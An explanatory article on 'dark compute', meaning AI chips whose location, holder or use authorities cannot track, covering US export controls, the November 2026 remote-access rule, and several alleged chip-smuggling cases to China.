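# Dark compute: AI chips outside authorised hands, what they could be used for, and the comparison with nuclear proliferation

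## What dark compute is

Dark compute is artificial intelligence (AI) computing power whose location, holder or use is unknown to the authority meant to control it. The term is informal and has no settled definition. Concern about it has grown because the United States restricts who is allowed to have the most capable AI chips, and because any international agreement to limit AI would need inspectors who could find such chips and check how they were being used.

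In 2026, federal prosecutors in California charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that the evidence includes a purchase order for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list for their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors allege, an associate of Lui's wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Servers of this type usually hold eight H100s each, which would make 216 chips, a small number by industry standards. If the allegations in the indictment are true, an official relying on the export papers would have looked for the servers in the wrong country, and could not have told which firm ran them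 or what they were used for.

### Chips and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built for large parallel calculations. Current AI models consist of billions of numbers, called weights, and running a model means repeatedly multiplying large tables of those numbers. An ordinary processor works through such a table a few entries at a time, while an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, released its H100 chip in 2022. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them. Other firms build them into servers, and resellers or cloud companies often stand between the server maker and the final user. A chip therefore passes through several companies, often in several countries, before anyone uses it.

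During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its numerical weights after each batch. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chip can do both, so a list of who owns which chips does not show how the owners are using them.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers (the "dense" figure, which excludes the speedup from skipping zeros). At that peak, which real workloads do not reach, one chip would complete about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

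American export law uses a different unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip can usually double its speed by working on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same result whichever format the maker advertises. Analysts who want a total for many kinds of chip more often convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power. Both units leave out some things that affect performance, such as memory. Nvidia's later H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100e, although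 it is better for some work, especially inference.

According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in place of one large one. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

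### Who may have them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that could serve its military modernisation. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits. A year later BIS closed that gap. The earlier rule had set its limits partly by the speed of the connections between chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS replaced that test with performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including some through which goods might reach China. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It also barred unlicensed shipments to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau.

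In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licence requirements to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule favoured 18 countries, set quotas for many others, and introduced a control on the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in place, but BIS did not replace the Diffusion Rule.

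For the next eighteen months, a worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for three groups of countries that it regards as security risks and for companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A data-centre company in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur could buy H100s without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what their economies would suggest. The rules on direct sales to China also loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips, subject to conditions.

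### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on publication three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Remote access means using chips in somebody else's data centre, normally by renting them, without taking possession of them. Like other recent federal texts, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order by President Trump.

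The central provision applies in every country. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, from China and Russia to Haiti and Zimbabwe. Twelve million TPP is the peak output of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The servers in the Lui indictment, at eight chips each, would come to about 3.4 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as low, because the Diffusion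 Rule would have counted more than twice as much computing power as a small order, which a company could export without a licence.

Several provisions guard against evasion. The 12 million threshold covers capacity in one building or across "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single pool. Under that wording, a Chinese firm could apparently rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected centres and stay below the threshold, though using all three for one training run would presumably link them. Access through an intermediary also counts. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so does access by a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later makes them available to a restricted company on this scale,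 BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, for which the operator needs authorisation.

The rule's treatment of what an exporter knows bears directly on dark compute. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Sellers used to be fairly comfortable not knowing, but the rule gives them a reason to stop a shipment when they lack this information.

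A separate provision now requires a licence for covered chips to enter, or change hands within, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a user, place or use other than the authorised one, to be higher than normal in these countries. It will decide applications case by case and may add countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), these reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption does not apply to the worldwide control on data centres. An American cloud company may therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of that site to a Chinese customer.

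The reports will give BIS a running list of where sellers sent their chips, but not of where the chips are now. Lui's 27 servers also had papers, which covered their journey only as far as Kuala Lumpur. A sale to a Malaysian buyer needed no licence at the time, but it would now involve an application and some questions before the servers left California.

The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and tightens the conditions on which foundries may make advanced chips for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The foundry change closes off another way for chips to go missing, because a chip made for a disguised customer never appears in the seller's records. Data centres that already provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to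 continue doing so.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. For years it advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to give it this authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that BIS itself seemed to think it needed a new statute. BIS now says that part of the ban dates from its 2023 rule, in which the words "for an entity" always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that read the words more narrowly to report themselves. If BIS's reading holds, some of the rental business of 2024 and 2025 was unlawful, although nearly everyone in it treated it as legal, as BIS itself apparently did in its published advice.

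The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates predates November, although Holland & Knight list it among that month's changes. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country into a group of close partners from 10 July. Under the enforcement policy at the time, that move would have ended the country's AI chip licence requirement, so BIS wrote the requirement back in and exempted named recipients: government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Approval does not lift controls based on the chips' end use, including the new control on data centres. On that wording, an approved Emirati operator would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese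 company.

Within a week, BIS also added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six other companies in the region to its Entity List. Shipping controlled goods to a foreign party on the list requires a licence, which BIS normally refuses. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports a former White House official's complaint that the listing lacks a clause covering foreign-made goods, but notes that a separate worldwide control already covers the advanced chips made in Taiwan.

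### Unknown to whom

The term "dark compute" comes up in discussions of how to verify an AI agreement between rival powers. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the writer Naci Cankaya uses it for chips that a verifier cannot account for. Their number is the total number of chips that exist minus the number inspectors have traced. Cankaya proposes a tamper-evident record of every chip TSMC has made, which would establish the total. A broader definition also includes chips that inspectors have found but whose work they cannot see. This definition is better for most purposes, because people's fears about AI chips are about what somebody might do with them.

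Cankaya also argues that nobody has a legitimate reason to hide an AI data centre from the law. That may be right, but authorities can lose track of chips that nobody is hiding, for example when a cloud company fails and its creditors sell the servers, or when a reseller keeps poor records. Calling chips "dark" therefore describes what an authority doesn't know about them and doesn't imply guilt. Chips can also be only partly accounted for. Megaspeed bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 onwards, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Those purchases are on record, but American investigators have spent more than two years trying to establish whether the company diverted any of the chips to China, and they don't yet have an answer.

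Whether a chip is dark depends on who is trying to account for it. If the charge about the 27 servers is true, BIS would not know where they are, but the company that runs them would, and so very likely would the local officials who approved its building and power supply. To Beijing they would be ordinary Chinese computers. Similarly, if American intelligence had found a military data centre in China by satellite, both governments would know of it. An inspector working for some future treaty body might not, because China had not declared it and the Americans did not wish to reveal how they found it. Much of the public argument is implicitly from Washington's point of view, and a figure for chips "unaccounted for" means little unless the reader knows who cannot account for them.

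An authority may not know where a chip is, who holds it, or what it is running, and any one of these can be unknown while the others are known. If a server's registered owner secretly moves it from Johor to Shenzhen, the authority knows who holds it but not where it is. If the owner sells it to a stranger who leaves it in the same rack, the authority has the right location on record but the wrong holder. When chips are rented, the operator holds them and a customer uses them, and an exporter may know a good deal about the operator and nothing about the customer. American controls cover these facts unevenly. The licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours depends on location, the Entity List on the recipient's identity, and the November rule on who the customer is. Apart from one exclusion, for recommendation software, the November rule has little to do with what the customer computes.

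An arms-control inspector is concerned mainly with the computation being done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides the inspector's task into checking the work a state has declared and ruling out undeclared work. For declared work, the inspector checks that the model came from the reported training run and has the properties claimed for it. Undeclared work could run on chips in a known data centre, or in a data centre or large scattered collection of chips that outsiders don't know about.

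Known and unknown sites call for different evidence. At a known site, an inspector can in principle meter the electricity, tap the traffic between chips, and check whether the declared work accounts for everything the machines did. Baker and colleagues think such methods could eventually work, though many of the devices do not yet exist or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat. An inspector who does not know where a site is cannot use these methods and has to rely on production records and on people, such as whistleblowers or intelligence sources.

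Whether chips count as dark also depends on scale. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which they take to be the level relevant to frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The roughly 216 chips in the Lui indictment fall well short of that. They would count as dark for BIS, which is concerned with single shipments, but would be too few to matter under the kind of treaty Baker and colleagues have in mind.

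### Hard cases

A smuggled H100 in China that only chooses which shoes to show visitors to a shopping site is still dark compute, though most people would call the use harmless. BIS doesn't know where the chip is or who has it, and has no way to learn what it does. The November rule also makes disclosure a condition for this kind of work. Under one of its exclusions, a data centre abroad may provide a Chinese retailer with more than 12 million TPP without a licence if the retailer uses it exclusively to rank or suggest products or content, but the supplier must report the customer and the amount to BIS. (Katten warn that the rule's own preamble seems to contradict the exclusion.) A smuggled chip's use goes unreported, and its holder could switch it to something else at any time.

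Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are hardly dark if the operator knows its customer and would tell BIS on request, though the word is often stretched to cover them. The chips are where the records place them, and the operator is a registered business. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes such renting as something Chinese companies had been able to do under the earlier controls, although it may be unwelcome in Washington. The arrangement becomes dark when the customer is a shell company whose owners nobody has traced, or when the concern is what the chips are used for and nobody has asked. The worldwide control does not apply below 12 million TPP, so a Chinese firm can still rent some 700 H100s in a third country without any licence for the remote access as such. Unless some other provision applies, BIS may never learn what the firm trained on them.

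An H200 that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company under licence is not dark compute, because BIS knows the buyer and the US government has consented to the sale. It can become dark compute later if the buyer resells it or puts it to a use that the licence did not cover. Licensed chips will probably add more to Chinese computing power than smuggled ones, because there are likely to be more of them. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that, according to licensing data from a congressional committee, the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in about six months. The amount of dark compute a rival has is therefore a poor measure of its computing power.

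Chips made by Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend line is an alternative to Nvidia's, fit the definition less easily. Nobody diverted them from an authorised American destination, because they never had one. BIS still asserts some authority over them. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's summary of its guidance, it said that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules and that prospective users should first confirm that the supplier had all the necessary authorisations. By the letter of the definition, an Ascend cluster in an unknown place is dark to BIS, though Beijing rejects BIS's claim to control it and few users inside China have reason to respect that claim. An inspector under a treaty between the United States and China would have a far better claim. For that inspector, Chinese-made chips could be the largest problem, because American sellers' records do not contain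 them and TSMC's records would list only the chips TSMC had made.

Gaming cards raise the opposite difficulty, because no authority has set out to control them. The 2023 rule leaves out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. A warehouse of such cards is therefore not dark under BIS's rules, even if BIS knows little about it. Together, 2,500 cards just under the limit have about as much peak arithmetic as the 12 million TPP that triggers the November rule, but that rule counts only listed chips, so the warehouse's total would be zero. Slower links between the cards and smaller memories make such a pool much less useful for training than its combined TPP suggests. Baker and colleagues nevertheless include large decentralised collections of chips among the things an inspector would have to rule out. If a treaty capped total computing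 power, the same warehouse would become dark on the day the treaty came into force.

In the last case, a leading American laboratory lawfully holds all its chips at an address every government knows, but secretly uses a tenth of them for a training run. BIS would have no grounds to object, because export law does not govern what an American company trains at home. The run would clearly violate an agreement that required states to declare large training runs, but an inspector could not detect the violation by counting the chips in the building.

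## How chips reach unauthorised users

Nearly all the chip diversion cases that courts and investigators have made public began with an ordinary purchase. A company with a plausible name ordered servers, the seller's compliance staff approved the order, and the goods left the warehouse with shipping papers. The deception consisted of false statements about the buyer, the goods or the destination.

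### Where sellers and governments lose sight of a server

Nvidia sells mostly to large partners that it knows well. For larger servers, it supplies chips already mounted on baseboards, which are circuit boards that connect up to eight chips. Server makers such as Super Micro and Lenovo build their machines around these boards. They may sell the machines to the firms that will use them, to cloud companies that rent them out, or to distributors that resell them. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport and customs papers for other firms' goods, then moves the machines. Each seller usually deals only with its own buyer and has to take that buyer's word for where the machines go next.

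The US government learns of a shipment mainly from the declaration the exporter files when the goods leave the country, and from a licence application if the destination requires one. A sale between two American companies produces neither document. Until November 2026, shipping these servers to Malaysia or Singapore required no licence, and BIS had no routine way of knowing whether they were later shipped elsewhere.

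Chips can reach an unauthorised user by four routes. A buyer can lie about who will use them or where they will go. Someone who bought them lawfully can resell them to a person who could not lawfully buy them. A cloud company in a third country can rent them out, and a thief can steal them. Many of the criminal cases combine a resale with a lie about the final user.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant and the court papers do not name it, but AP reported that Super Micro issued a statement the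 same day explaining its connection to the men.

In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff.

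Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in this way during 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Justice Department presents that figure as a minimum for those few weeks and gives no total for the whole scheme, though some press accounts, including *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), treat it as the total. This is the best-documented case, yet even if the allegations are true, the total diverted could be anywhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

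When Super Micro's auditors checked the servers in August 2025, prosecutors say, the real ones were already in China and the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases, and some of the same replicas were displayed again. The day before, surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered officials' questions.

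Both checks apparently consisted largely of counting boxes and reading labels, since a replica would have failed any test that involved switching it on. The alleged role of insiders is more troubling. Export controls rely on the seller to question the buyer, which works only if the two have separate interests. Here a board member of the seller allegedly helped write the buyer's answers, so better record-keeping by the compliance staff might only have collected more false documents.

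Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. He is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and no court has ruled on the sums.

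Super Micro says that it has cooperated with investigators and that the men's alleged conduct broke its policies. In August, after an independent review, it announced that its current senior managers had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. It is less clear who the final users were. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was a Thai firm and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The Justice Department's announcement does not identify either company.

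### False destinations

The indictment of Greg Lui, whose 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur, alleges a simpler scheme with no replicas. Prosecutors say that from 2023 to 2024 his company, Earthmade Computer, gave suppliers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, and that freight forwarders in those countries sent the servers on to buyers in China, including the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* lists one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Lui first appeared in court on 1 October 2026, and the claims in the indictment remain allegations.

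Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. A shipping company normally earns a fee for moving somebody else's goods. If it pays for the goods itself, the real customer is probably somebody else, and the seller at least has reason to ask who. Prosecutors have the bank records for this case, but BIS would not have seen the payments when the servers left Los Angeles.

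In another case, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to obtain millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes the defendants as seeking the chips, which does not establish that any arrived.

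On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people under Taiwanese law over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100. According to EconoTimes, 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. There has been no verdict yet. The charges suggest that the unauthorised trade has expanded to newer Nvidia chips, and that it continued after Washington began to license sales of the older H200.

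### Purchases and resales inside the United States

A smuggler can also start with a purchase that involves no export. Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, is a clear example. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texan company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million of the funding came from China.

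The Wire China traced the transactions through the court papers. Hao Global, a shell company, bought the chips from Lenovo's business in North Carolina. The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was American, but it was an unnamed company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the goods from a loading bay in North Carolina, where Lenovo's role in the sale ended, then took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo has called this a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied, and nothing in the court papers suggests that it was involved in the scheme.

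The second order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. Hsu's customer this time was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, but he told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025. The group then moved to warehouses around New York, where prosecutors say workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Exporters described the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably for shipment on to China. Fanyue Gong, accused of directing the relabelling, and Benlin Yuan, accused of organising inspectors for the Hong Kong buyer, have pleaded not guilty.

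Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That is under a third of the $160 million reported in headlines, which includes attempted shipments. Published reports don't show who ended up with the chips that arrived. Fortune Global is a logistics firm, and the Wire China traced it to another logistics firm, Shengda, in Shenzhen. Both seem unlikely to have wanted thousands of AI chips for their own use.

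The announcement came on the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Many of the chips in the case were therefore of a type the government was about to allow to be sold there. Hsu's exports were still crimes because he never had a licence. A licensed sale would also have left BIS with a record of the buyer.

The Janford case, which led to charges in November 2025, involved resold chips. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks, an Alabama distributor, acquired Nvidia chips lawfully and then sold them to Janford Realtor, a Florida company that was a property business in name only. Prosecutors allege that Janford exported 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. Dennis puts the payments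 from China at $3.89 million. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Bitworks' founder, Brian Curtis Raymond, and Janford's Hon Ning Ho among the four people charged with conspiracy. Nvidia and the server maker could each have checked their own customer properly without learning about Janford, because the chips were sold to Janford only later.

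Dennis puts the total value of diverted hardware in the Super Micro, Earthmade, Gatekeeper and Janford cases at roughly $974 million. Of the four figures in that total, one is a minimum covering a few weeks, one is an alleged total, one includes failed exports, and one is a set of bank transfers. The sum roughly indicates the money involved but does not measure what reached China.

### Theft

None of these cases involves an allegation that anyone stole chips from their owner. The closest is an episode in Operation Gatekeeper. In May 2025, after a tip, BIS sent an undercover agent to a warehouse in New Jersey and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently concluded that thieves had taken them. A person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. BIS pretended to agree, let a team inspect the chips in a BIS warehouse and received the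 money in a government account. Agents then detained three lorries that came to collect the chips.

Published records contain few thefts of AI chips, although the chips are valuable enough to attract thieves. This is probably because theft is discovered sooner than fraudulent purchase. An owner who finds servers missing will normally report them, with serial numbers, within days, while a seller deceived by a fraudulent buyer has been paid and may notice nothing for months. Some companies might also keep thefts quiet to avoid embarrassment.

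### Megaspeed and rented chips

Remote access does not require moving the servers, so the seller and BIS may know exactly where the servers are without knowing who uses them. None of the criminal cases above is about renting remote access.

Renting can be hard to distinguish from diversion. A cloud company with many Chinese customers has good reason to buy far more chips than its home market needs, and so does a company that plans to ship them to China. Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm that BIS put on its Entity List in November, is suspected of diversion but describes itself as a lawful cloud business.

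ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026) reports that Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer and took its present name in March 2023. Its total assets grew about ninetyfold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. On paper, Huang, then its chief executive, had given up her directorship and shares by November 2023, and the shares had gone to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman. Singapore's government nevertheless says she was one of the firm's key controllers when it opened an investigation in February 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but in May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), quoted an employee who said she was still the boss. Culper stood to profit from such claims, but the Singaporean government's account also suggests that she kept some control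 after November 2023.

Singapore's investigation covers possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. The authorities questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive and withheld her passport. They suspected her of playing down her role but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime. American officials have separately alleged that she worked for Chinese intelligence. The FBI is investigating, and the US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Beijing has called the espionage claim "groundless", according to The Indian Express. Megaspeed says that reports about its supply chain lack verifiable evidence and that it has cooperated with BIS inspections. It has also hired outside lawyers to investigate. As of early December 2026, no authority had published a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips.

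Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid questions about his ties to the former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The question for chip controls is whether Nvidia was too lenient with a large customer. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) describes letters in which three House committee chairmen cited reports that the company had interfered in export-control investigations, including those into Megaspeed. The letters do not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong.

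Huang answered House members' questions under oath in a closed session on 1 December. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said that they were Nvidia's. The committees intend to release a transcript, but for now this account of Huang's testimony relies on Meeks's summary.

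Two days later, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and wanted to find out what had happened. His statement concerns Nvidia's beliefs, so it could be true even if a customer diverted thousands of chips. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that he told senators Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and deployed software to help detect smuggling. The accounts of the two sessions contain no new evidence about where Megaspeed's chips are. Meeks plans further hearings after Democrats take control of Congress in January,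 and the House chairmen want four bills on chip controls, including the Remote Access Security Act, added to the annual defence bill.

### Why enforcement is hard

BIS is a small agency for the work it has, and Dennis notes that its budget is a fraction of the money at stake in the smuggling cases. It has also lost experienced staff. The Wire China describes a steady departure of employees since the start of 2025 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on slowing China's technological progress. These losses matter because the work is slow and labour-intensive. Gatekeeper required an undercover agent, a staged ransom exchange and surveillance of several warehouses to recover a number of chips that would be very small for a large AI company. The November rule adds to the agency's work by requiring licence applications for five countries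 and monthly reports from exporters.

The controls also act mainly at the border. When Lenovo sold to Hao Global, BIS had no export to examine, and there was only Hsu's written acknowledgement that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. At the border, officials saw a description such as "computer servers", or a destination that was permitted at the time. American law still applies to the goods after export, so moving a controlled server from Malaysia to China without a licence is an offence in the United States, but enforcing that law at a Malaysian port depends on the Malaysian authorities.

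Governments along the route have their own laws and priorities. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed concerns whether somebody made false declarations, not whether chips reached China. Its decision on the former chief executive doesn't contradict the Entity List entry either, because BIS needs only a significant risk to list a company, not the proof required in a criminal case. In the Earthmade case, one of Lui's associates allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that the 27 servers had gone to China, so the associate presumably expected no trouble under Malaysian law. Taiwan has been more active, with its own indictment and inquiries at Super Micro's offices, but Chang remains there, outside American custody.

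Prosecutions also come long after the alleged exports. Lui was charged in October 2026 over alleged exports that ended in 2024. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went to China in spring 2025, most of a year before anyone was arrested, and Liaw is not due in court until May 2027. A conviction may deter other brokers, but it will not recover servers already running in China. Charges may also fail to produce a conviction. EconoTimes surveyed five federal cases and notes that a court excluded key evidence in one of them.

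Enforcement relies heavily on tips. Agents found the New Jersey warehouse through one, and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the Wire China that BIS ought to be able to pay for them. A bill in Congress would increase the incentives for whistleblowers. Grunewald also thinks that server makers such as Lenovo may need to check their customers more carefully, since Nvidia cannot do it for them. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agrees that sellers should do more but expects some smuggling to continue regardless, because stopping all of it would cost the government more than it was worth. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many chips get through, and criminal cases are a poor guide to the number because they include only people who were caught.

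## How many chips are unaccounted for

Nobody knows how many AI chips have left authorised hands, because the people who move them hide them. Researchers estimate the number in two main ways. They can add up the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered, then correct for undiscovered cases. Or they can compare the number of chips a company or country bought with the number known to be there.

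Any correction for undetected cases is largely a guess. Comparing purchases with a physical count avoids that guess, but the difference also includes chips that are in storage, in transit or broken. Megaspeed is the only large case where someone has done such a count. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports that Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 processors Megaspeed had imported by November 2025. That leaves some 50,000 without a known location. Part of the gap may be innocent, as The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) cites a report of uninstalled Nvidia chips at a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia.

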